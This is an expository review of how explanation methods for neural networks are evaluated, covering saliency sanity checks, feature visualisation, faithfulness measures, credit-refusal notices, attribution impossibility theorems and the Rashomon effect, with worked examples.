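In 2018, researchers often judged saliency methods by how good the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the maps depended on the model at all. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same after those weights are destroyed can't be explaining what the network learned.

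They took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. For one large network this took 17 stages. After each stage they redrew the map for the same picture and compared it with the original. In a separate test they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because the labels it learned have no connection with the pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give a medical example to explain the test. If an explanation stays the same when the model is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it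 does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient map but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, was just as insensitive to the weights. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted parts of the image that a viewer would find reasonable.

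The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation, and the maps were similar when compared without their plus and minus signs. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The method multiplies its gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline the picture can remain visible in the map whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

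Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a model or training. Adebayo and colleagues traced the source of these edges in a very simple convolutional network. Across a uniform patch of an image, neighbouring units switch on and off in the same pattern, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The outline comes from how the network scans the image and appears without any learning.

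### What re-examination corrected

The conclusion about Guided Backpropagation was too strong. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the test pictures usually contained one centred object, which determined the label. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a trained network should attend to the digit. An untrained network may also respond most to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. The two networks' maps can then be similar even if the method describes both networks correctly.

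Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, the network had to classify digits as whole or missing half. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly between trained and untrained networks. For the paired photographs, the trained network's map covered only the picture that determined the label, while the comparison networks' maps covered both. Because Yona and Greenfeld had designed the tasks, they knew which region was correct, and both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted it.

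*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) rightly concludes that a failed randomisation test shows that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's built-in structure is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. Failing the test does not prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general.

Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests, that a method which ignores the model cannot explain it. But their correction also makes passing weaker evidence that a method is accurate. If Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass once the task is suitable, the tests can't show which is better. A method can also pass and still make serious errors. The plain gradient passed in 2018, although Sundararajan and colleagues had shown in 2017 that it assigns no importance to an input whose effect has levelled off.

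The warning about visual inspection still holds. On ordinary pictures of single objects, a map from an untrained network can look as sensible as one from a trained network. These are also the pictures where viewers are most likely to think the model sees what they see.

### Do synthetic images show how a network handles real ones?

Feature visualisation needs a different test because it describes a unit's general behaviour rather than a single decision. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first showed that someone who controls a network can make its feature visualisations show arbitrary pictures while barely changing how it behaves on ordinary photographs. Most developers don't intend to do this, so the more important question was whether the visualisations are reliable for a network that nobody has tampered with.

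Geirhos and colleagues check which units an image activates as the network processes it. Suppose a unit in the last layer responds to cats. If its synthetic image captures how the network recognises cats, the image should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do, such as units that respond to paws or fur. The researchers tested this on Inception-V1, a standard image network. They chose its last layer because they knew that each unit there gives the score for one label.

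For each layer, the researchers measured how strongly the activations for two images correlated. They scaled the results so that 1 was the average for two photographs with the same label, such as two cats, which was the highest similarity they could expect. The average for two photographs with different labels, such as a cat and an aeroplane, was set to 0 to represent unrelated images. They then compared synthetic images with photographs that had the same label. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used ten randomly chosen labels, with ten synthetic images for each.

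Similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the network's processing of a synthetic cat differed from its processing of a real cat about as much as its processing of a real aeroplane did. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image need not reproduce every texture of a photograph. But the gap extended into layers that other researchers had described as detecting parts of objects, where the network should process an image that explains how it recognises cats much as it processes a real cat.

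To test whether any unusual image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison using two other collections of photographs as the standard, including one made up entirely of objects the network had never learned to name. Photographs of the same kind of object within these collections still took much more similar paths than the synthetic images did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not fully explain the result, though synthetic images may simply be stranger than any photograph. The experiment covered one network and one way of producing the images, and other networks might give different results.

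Passing the check would not prove that an image was reliable, either. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic picture of a cow in a meadow would follow the same path as the photographs, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### How little a maximum reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much people can learn from such images, even if the optimisation works perfectly. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for an input $x$. An ideal pair of visualisations would show the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. If these explain the unit, people should be able to use them to predict its activation for a new input.

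Someone who knows only the two values can always guess the midpoint, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that in the worst case nobody can do better. Let $D$ be any rule that turns the visualisations into predictions. For every function $f$ there is another function $f'$ with exactly the same visualisations for which

$$\max_x\,\bigl|f'(x)-D(x)\bigr|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

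A unit with a single input between 0 and 1 shows how the proof works. One such unit gives 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Both have their lowest value at an input of 0 and their highest at an input of 1, so their visualisations are the same. But at 0.5 the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1. Any single prediction for that input must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and someone who sees only the visualisations can't tell whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

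The result holds for neural networks and for several much simpler kinds of function, including those that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of the range. Exact prediction is always possible only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. A user who knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one input to the next can sometimes tell whether it will be high or low. In each of these favourable cases, the user already knows a lot about the function before looking at the picture.

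The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that feature visualisations are usually misleading. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn, but nobody knows how often ordinary training produces units that behave this way. In an experiment by Judy Borowski and colleagues, people used feature visualisations to pick which of two photographs strongly activated a unit. They did better than chance, and better still when they were given real photographs that had activated the unit. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a viewer's guesses may be right for some units, but she cannot tell in advance which ones. They recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses about a network and other evidence to confirm them, which fits both the theorem and the experiment.

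### Measuring faithfulness

Randomisation tests can expose an explanation method whose output does not depend on the model, but they do not measure how faithful a particular explanation is. Measuring that directly would require comparing the explanation with the model's actual reasoning, which nobody can read.

Camburu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using a model in which one part selects some of the words in a text and another predicts the sentiment from those words alone. They discarded texts in which the selection might have passed on information about the other words, so they knew that the unselected words in the remaining texts had contributed nothing. LIME, SHAP and a third method still sometimes ranked one of these words as the most important in the text. The test catches definite errors, but it works only for models in which some words are known to have no effect.

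For other models, researchers alter the input and watch the output. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the answer that needs explaining, and let $R$ be the set of features that an explanation names. *Sufficiency* is the fall in the score when only the named features remain:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

A low value is good, because it means that the named features are almost enough to produce the answer. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score when the tester removes the named features and keeps the rest:

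$$\mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A high value is good here, because it means that the answer depended on those features.

*Infidelity* applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The tester changes the input in various ways and checks how well the numbers predict the change in the score:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

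The list of attributions is $\phi$, and $I$ is the amount that the tester subtracts from each feature. The attributions predict that the score will fall by $\phi^{\top}I$, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower values are better.

### One refusal, two rankings

All three measures seem reasonable, yet they can contradict one another. Suppose a lender's model gives an application a score of 0.9 for refusal. Three facts count against the applicant: late payments, high debt and a short credit history. To remove a fact, the tester replaces it with a typical value from an approved application. The model then gives these scores:

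| Facts that remain | Score for refusal |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| High debt and short history | 0.8 |
| Late payments and high debt | 0.6 |
| Late payments and short history | 0.5 |
| Late payments only | 0.5 |
| High debt only | 0.2 |
| Short history only | 0.2 |

One explanation of the refusal names late payments, and another names high debt. The score falls by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when only late payments are left and by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 when only high debt is left, so late payments are the better explanation by sufficiency. But removing late payments lowers the score by only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, while removing high debt lowers it by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so high debt is the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

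Neither measure is wrong. Late payments have the largest effect on their own. High debt does little on its own, but together with a short history it almost guarantees a refusal, and removing the debt removes this combined effect. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of heatmaps commonly assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is not true of this model.

Infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries, so it does not settle which explanation is accurate. If she removes one fact at a time, the attributions with zero infidelity are 0.1 for late payments, 0.4 for high debt and 0.3 for short history. If she removes two at a time, they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. High debt is the most important fact in the first test, and late payments are in the second.

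Removing features can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey patches or a sentence with missing words, so the score may fall because the input is strange. One remedy is to retrain the model after each removal, but this tests a different model from the one that made the decision. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, add that the choice of replacement values can favour explanation methods that use the same values as their baseline. They also observe that an explanation of a model that guesses at random can score well. An accurate explanation of a bad model is still accurate, so a high faithfulness score does not show that the model is good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes assessing faithfulness as an open problem, with results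 that can vary with the task and the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some test, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This approach is sensible for someone who wants a rough guide to what a model relies on, but it is less help in ruling out error, since the error may lie in the part the explanation leaves out.

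### Does disagreement make faithfulness meaningless?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the most developed account of why the measures conflict. They construct one model and one decision with three explanations, each of which is best by a different one of the three measures. They then rewrite eight published measures in a common form. Each measure requires choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

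The conflict might arise because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or because they are measuring the same quantity with imperfect instruments. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a third possibility fits the eight measures better: researchers all want the explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but an explanation such as "high debt" can be read as different claims. It could mean that the application would have done much better without the debt, which is true in the example above, or that the debt was enough for a refusal, which is false.

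Some researchers have judged several measures of faithfulness too unreliable for real use. A sceptic might go further and conclude that faithfulness is whatever the tester chooses to measure, so a company can pick the measure that makes its explanations look good. Shanklin and colleagues reply that a concrete use can justify one measure over another. An explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it can determine what it should assert, and whether that assertion is true is then a definite question about the model.

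The reply is a good one, and it applies to the claim that a model uses the same cues as an expert. This claim means that the expert's cues affect the model's output and other cues do not. Supporting it therefore requires showing both that removing the expert's cues changes the output and that removing everything else leaves it nearly the same. Even good results on both tests would not show what procedure the model follows, because all eight measures test only how outputs respond to inputs.

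### Notices of credit refusal

Shanklin and colleagues test their reply on a case with legal consequences. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the regulator's official interpretation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In 2022 the regulator said the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the requirement remains.

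Congress intended the notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and report an innocuous reason. The notices should also help applicants see where they fell short and correct mistakes in their records.

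Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when the lender uses a machine-learning model. They group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. They then use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. (Whether Shapley values can single out what a model computes is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

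The notice is meant to tell the applicant why the lender refused her instead of approving her, so the reference applicant should be someone who only just qualified. One of the regulator's own examples similarly compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature.

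It is harder to settle how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history who also uses most of her available credit. Together these two factors add 4 points to her risk score, but either one alone adds nothing. A missed payment adds 3 points and a series of recent credit enquiries adds 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation gives each of the two interacting factors 2 of the 4 points, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payment and the enquiries. If the credit bureau had misreported her credit use, correcting that figure would lower her score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors, but the notice would give her no reason to check it.

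Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose the applicant has two bad entries, either of which is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would get credit for it, and the notice might omit the penalty's cause. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. The legal setting justifies a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but it does not determine whether the "principal reasons" are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility or those whose correction would help the applicant most. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, and each could defend its notice as faithful.

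## Whether an explanation can single out what the model computes

Suppose a lender chooses one measure of faithfulness and gives an applicant scores that are correct by that measure. The same scores can also be correct for a different model that would treat her in the opposite way. The argument that a model decides as people do therefore needs both a true explanation and *identifiability*, which means that the evidence fits only one account of what the model computes.

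### One score for opposite behaviour

A model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the model is $f(x)=x$, the baseline is $x=0$, and the case to be explained is $x=1$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute the whole difference, +1, to this feature because there is no other.

Now take a model whose output climbs from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at $x=1$ and keeps falling:

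$$g(x)=\begin{cases}4x & \text{if } x\le 0.5\\ 3-2x & \text{if } x>0.5\end{cases}$$

SHAP compares the output at 1 with the output at 0, so its attribution is again +1. Integrated Gradients uses the slope along the whole path and also gives +1, because a slope of 4 over half the distance contributes 2 and a slope of −2 over the other half contributes −1. Yet if the applicant raises her feature from 1 to 1.1, her score rises under $f$ and falls under $g$.

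The output of a third model, $h$, rises from 0 to 1 at $x=0.5$ and falls back to 0 by $x=1$. The feature's attribution is 0, as it is for a model that ignores the feature, but at $x=1$ the output of $h$ is falling as steeply as that of $g$.

| Model | Attribution | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$, a straight line | +1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g$, up to 2 and down to 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.8 |
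| $h$, up to 1 and down to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| A model that ignores the feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four attributions are correct. A score of +1 means that the output is 1 higher at the case than at the baseline, which is true here. But people usually draw conclusions that do not follow from such scores. An applicant who learns that her income counted +1 towards approval will probably conclude that a higher income would help, and a reviewer who sees a 0 beside income will conclude that the model does not use it.

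### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if, like Integrated Gradients, it divides up the whole difference from the baseline output (here an average over the baseline inputs):

$$\sum_{j}\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

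Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs. We call a method *linear* if, when $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and their inventors presented such properties as reasons to use them. The two properties extend the one-feature example to models with many features, because any $f_j$ can have the shape of $g$ or $h$.

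The theorems describe the user of an explanation as someone running a hypothesis test. She wants to check a claim about the model, such as "a small increase in this feature raises the output", against the rival claim that it lowers the output. She has some rule that takes the attributions and tells her to keep the claim or reject it, and the rule may involve chance. Its *specificity* is the probability that it keeps the claim when the claim is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it rejects the claim when the rival is true:

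$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\Pr[\text{keep}],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1}\Pr[\text{reject}]$$

$\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models for which the claim is true, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains those for which the rival is true. The symbol "inf" takes the lowest value over all the models in the set, so both figures are guarantees. A perfect rule would score 1 on each. Someone who ignores the explanation and rejects the claim with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule that relies on complete and linear attributions can guarantee more than that:

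$$\mathrm{Sens}+\mathrm{Spec}\le 1$$

The models $f$ and $g$ both have an attribution of +1, so the rule has to treat them alike. If it rejects the claim with probability $p$ at this score, it is right about $g$ with probability $p$ and right about $f$ with probability $1-p$. A more sophisticated rule doesn't help, because the attribution is the same for both models.

The result depends on two assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave one way near the case and differently elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, because otherwise there would be nowhere to change the function. When both conditions hold, one can fix the model's behaviour near the case and adjust the function further away to give the attribution any value. Bilodeau and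 colleagues apply the same reasoning to the practical tasks of finding a change that would reverse a decision and finding out whether a model relies on a *spurious signal*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

A guarantee over all possible models is a demanding standard, and a bank's model may never zigzag as $g$ does. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on trained networks to test whether the attributions could be used to predict how the networks respond to changed inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. The experiments matter as much as the proof because they show that the problem also occurs in networks people train.

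### What the theorems leave standing

For a linear model, the attributions are enough to single out what the model computes. The output changes at a constant rate with each feature, so dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its weight. In the lender's formula of 3 times income minus 2 times debt, income had a score of +6 for a change of 2, and 6 divided by 2 gives the weight of 3.

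The theorems also do not apply to infinitely small changes, which the plain gradient measures directly. The gradient, which is not a complete method, is 1 for $f$ and −2 for both $g$ and $h$, so it distinguishes the models that the complete methods do not. But no applicant can raise her income by an infinitely small amount, and the gradient at one point may not predict the effect of a £5,000 rise.

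A closer baseline can help too. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, $f$ gets +0.1 and $g$ gets −0.2, so the signs now match the effect of a small increase. A user who knows how large a change she cares about can choose the baseline accordingly. But the attribution is still a comparison with that one baseline, and she would need other baselines to learn about larger changes.

At that point she might as well have the model tested directly. If she wants to know whether an extra £5,000 of income would get the loan approved, the lender can add that amount to her income and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the task and then evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They show that it can outperform many more complicated attribution methods.

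A tester can easily run a small credit model thousands of times. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so with an image model she can try only a small fraction of the possible changes and must choose which to try. She must also keep the altered inputs realistic. If she doubles an applicant's income but leaves the ratio of debt to income the same, she has also doubled the applicant's debt, which she did not intend. Direct queries reliably show how the model behaves in the cases someone thinks to test, but not in other cases, and the applicant usually has no access to the model.

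### Many models for the same data

Attributions can fail to identify a model because different models share them. Identification can also fail when models that predict equally well have different explanations. Researchers call this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when two features carry much the same information, no ranking of the features can match every model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean. Suppose the two features are an applicant's income and her ratio of debt to income. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another run on the same data may produce an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that stays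 the same after retraining must be identical for both models, so if it places one feature above the other, it will be wrong about at least one of them.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of factor importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. They describe how, over 20 training runs of a credit model, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. A reviewer who compared the top factor with a loan officer's main reason would then conclude that the model reasons like the officer, or that it doesn't, depending on the random numbers at the start of training.

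Their remedy is to average the SHAP scores of 25 or more separately trained models. The ranking then changes less than 1% of the time, but interchangeable features are tied. This suits someone who wants to know which features are useful in the data, but it does not describe the single model the lender used to refuse the loan, which may rely almost entirely on income. The average would describe the lender's decisions only if the lender made them by averaging those models too.

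The instability also appears in explanations of models that use data other than tables of figures. *Signal or noise?* (2026) examined networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but their attribution maps correlated at only 0.52 on average. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising the heart's normal rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter.

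The same study notes that a stable map could still be ambiguous. When a map highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat, the network may be responding to its height, its shape or the length of the interval it ends. A cardiologist would approve of the map in all three cases, though she might care about only one of those properties.

### Six networks that predict how real a picture looks

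The consequences for human reasoning are clearest when the models learn from human judgments. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) examines how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. The researchers used a collection in which 25 people had rated each picture for authenticity and, separately, for quality. They excluded pictures whose prompts had asked for illustrations or other unrealistic content, which left 1,367.

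They took six image networks that other researchers had trained and kept the weights fixed. They attached a small network to each one and trained it to predict the average authenticity rating from the large network's output. They did this ten times per network, each time with different random starting weights for the small network and a different split of the pictures into training and test sets, which produced 60 models.

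Human ratings are noisy, which limits how well any model can predict them. When Re Depaolini and Hasson split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.50. From this they estimated that a perfect model could reach a correlation of at most about 0.82 with the average rating of all 25 raters, a limit called the noise ceiling. The two best networks, DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins, reached 0.63 and 0.62, almost 80% of the ceiling. The other four ranged from 0.50 to 0.56.

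The best networks could have reached these figures by detecting blur and other technical flaws, rather than by learning what makes a picture look real, because people's ratings of authenticity and quality were closely correlated (0.84). To check for this, Re Depaolini and Hasson removed whatever the quality ratings could account for and calculated how well each network still predicted authenticity. The correlations for the two VGG networks, an older design, were then almost zero (0.01 and 0.03), and their "authenticity" predictions followed people's ratings of quality more closely than people's ratings of authenticity. The other four networks retained correlations between 0.15 and 0.24, so they had learned a little that was specific to authenticity.

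| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | After removing quality |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

VGG19 predicted the ratings better than EfficientNetB3, but EfficientNetB3 had learned much more about authenticity in particular. Someone choosing between them as models of human judgment by their predictions alone would have picked the wrong one.

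Re Depaolini and Hasson then produced heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and multiscale pixel masking. The masking method covers a small square around each pixel in turn, repeats this with larger squares and records how far the predicted rating falls. When they retrained the small attached network, the heatmaps mostly stayed the same. For four of the six designs, including both VGG networks, Grad-CAM maps from different training runs correlated at 0.99. DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3 were less consistent, at 0.78 and 0.85, and their maps often marked different parts of the picture as the most important 5%. LIME maps from the same design correlated at 0.76 to 0.88.

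Agreement between designs was much weaker. Grad-CAM maps from the four networks that had learned something about authenticity tended to show low to moderate positive correlations, and the VGG maps looked different from the rest. LIME maps agreed little. Pixel-masking maps hardly correlated on average, except those from the two VGG networks, which correlated at 0.35. Agreement varied widely around the average, and the networks did highlight similar places in a few pictures.

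Some of this disagreement may come from the explanation methods. LIME's simple model reproduced the networks' responses only moderately well. Pixel masking takes so long that Re Depaolini and Hasson could not check whether its maps were stable within a design, so its near-zero correlations could be partly noise. Noise is less likely to explain the Grad-CAM and LIME results, because both methods gave similar maps when the same design was retrained and less similar ones when the design changed. However, the large networks' weights never changed, and retraining them from scratch might have made the maps within each design less similar.

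This is the Rashomon effect, and it bears directly on psychology. A researcher who had trained only Barlow Twins would have had good predictions of human ratings and heatmaps that barely changed between training runs. She could easily have published those heatmaps as a map of what makes pictures look real to people. A colleague who had trained only DenseNet161 would have had equally good predictions but different heatmaps. At most one set of heatmaps can be a complete account of the cues people use, and we can't tell which from the ratings or the heatmaps. Stable heatmaps aren't a sign of the right cues either, since the VGG heatmaps were among the most stable and those networks were mostly tracking quality.

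Averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, better than any single network. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest averaging as a way to use what the different designs have learned, and they produced heatmaps for the average by pixel masking, which took several hours per picture. But a third of the averaged models were VGG networks, so the average includes their reliance on quality, and its heatmap needs the same independent check as any other. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that heatmaps from models that predict behaviour well are, for now, only weak evidence about how people think.

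### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Weak evidence can still be worth following up. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that critics have judged post-hoc methods by the wrong standard, at least in science. A biologist who trains a network on tissue samples usually wants to learn about the tissue, so an explanation that is only roughly true of the network can still be useful to her, provided she states its limits and tests what it suggests.

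Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on sections of human pancreas. The usual account of the disease centres on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network relied more on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from islets to fat cells and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

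That finding no longer depends on the heatmap, because the measured distances would be the same even if the heatmap had misdescribed the network. The researchers used the heatmap to decide where to look, then relied on the measurements as evidence. The study also raises the hypothesis that fat cells harm the islets, which is a separate question.

Oh also replies to the complaint that post-hoc explanations are only approximations. Physicists and economists learn from models they know are simplified, Oh argues, and even a fully readable model approximates the world. Oh responds to the worry that people will trust such explanations too much by arguing that experts' accounts of their own judgments have the same weakness, and that researchers can at least examine an AI system's internal states systematically. Oh takes the impossibility theorems as a reason to design explanation methods for specific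 tasks instead of relying on general-purpose scores, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

The defence works where researchers test the explanation afterwards. Oh limits it to scientific models that researchers can access, and concedes that it rests largely on one case study. But when a judge or doctor sees a heatmap, it is often the last thing she considers before deciding, and nobody then tests what it suggests. The diabetes study also cannot show how often explanations lead researchers to something real, since unsuccessful leads seldom become case studies.

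### A perfect model with a perfect explanation

Better tools may not make the separate test unnecessary. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even if a model always predicted correctly and its explanation described it exactly, the explanation might not describe the world. Checking a model's reliability means comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and checking faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check involves comparing how the model works with how the world works.

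Three cases support the argument. In one, researchers had trained networks to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs but also the small letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. The maps were faithful on this point, because swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The X-rays of infected and healthy patients came from different sources, and the letters indicated the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps displayed the letters and the lungs in the same way, so the researchers could tell which signal was spurious only because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images had come from.

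Testing at new hospitals exposed that fault, but it would not expose a spurious signal that is present everywhere. Oh and Jin suppose that sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones when the X-ray is taken. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease would then make identical predictions for every patient, so collecting more data would not tell the two models apart. One X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would be enough, but none would turn up by chance. Someone would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions all its patients the same way, which requires already suspecting posture and knowing something about the disease.

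In the last case, which has no spurious signal, two models give the right answer for every possible input, but only one follows the same steps as the process in nature. Each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who happens to have the matching model will form a true belief about nature when she reads its explanation. But if she had been given the other model, she would have had exactly the same grounds for a false belief. Oh and Jin conclude that she has been lucky and does not know how nature works.

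Oh and Jin accept that allowing only models whose structure follows known causes can avoid the problem. But the knowledge then comes from the design assumptions and reaches only as far as they do. A designer can require a model to calculate lung damage before making a diagnosis, and the model may still calculate it in a way that has no counterpart in the body. More detailed explanations do not solve the problem by themselves either, because a description of a network's internal circuits is still a description of the network, and other descriptions may fit equally well.

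Even when a model is very simple, a faithful attribution may not reflect a fact about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reports that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other popular methods assign importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose a model estimates a parcel's weight from two readings, one of the parcel and its crate together and one of the crate alone. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so an attribution method will correctly report that the crate's weight matters to the model. But the crate's weight by itself gives no information about the parcel's, so a reader who took the score to mean that heavy crates go with light parcels would be mistaken.

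Oh and Jin's conclusion is compatible with Oh's earlier defence. An explanation of a reliable model can suggest how something might work, and outside evidence can then support or refute the suggestion. Scientists seem to accept this in practice, since few would publish a mechanism based on a heatmap alone. People who infer from a heatmap that a model reasons as they do rarely require such outside evidence.

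### From pictures of cues to tests of cues

The argument also applies when a model imitates human judgment, as in the study of authenticity ratings. Re Depaolini and Hasson's networks predicted the ratings fairly well, but even perfect predictions and perfectly faithful heatmaps would not have shown that people relied on the highlighted regions. Quality played the same role as posture in the X-ray example. It was so closely correlated with authenticity that tests on ordinary pictures could hardly distinguish a model that tracked one from a model that tracked the other.

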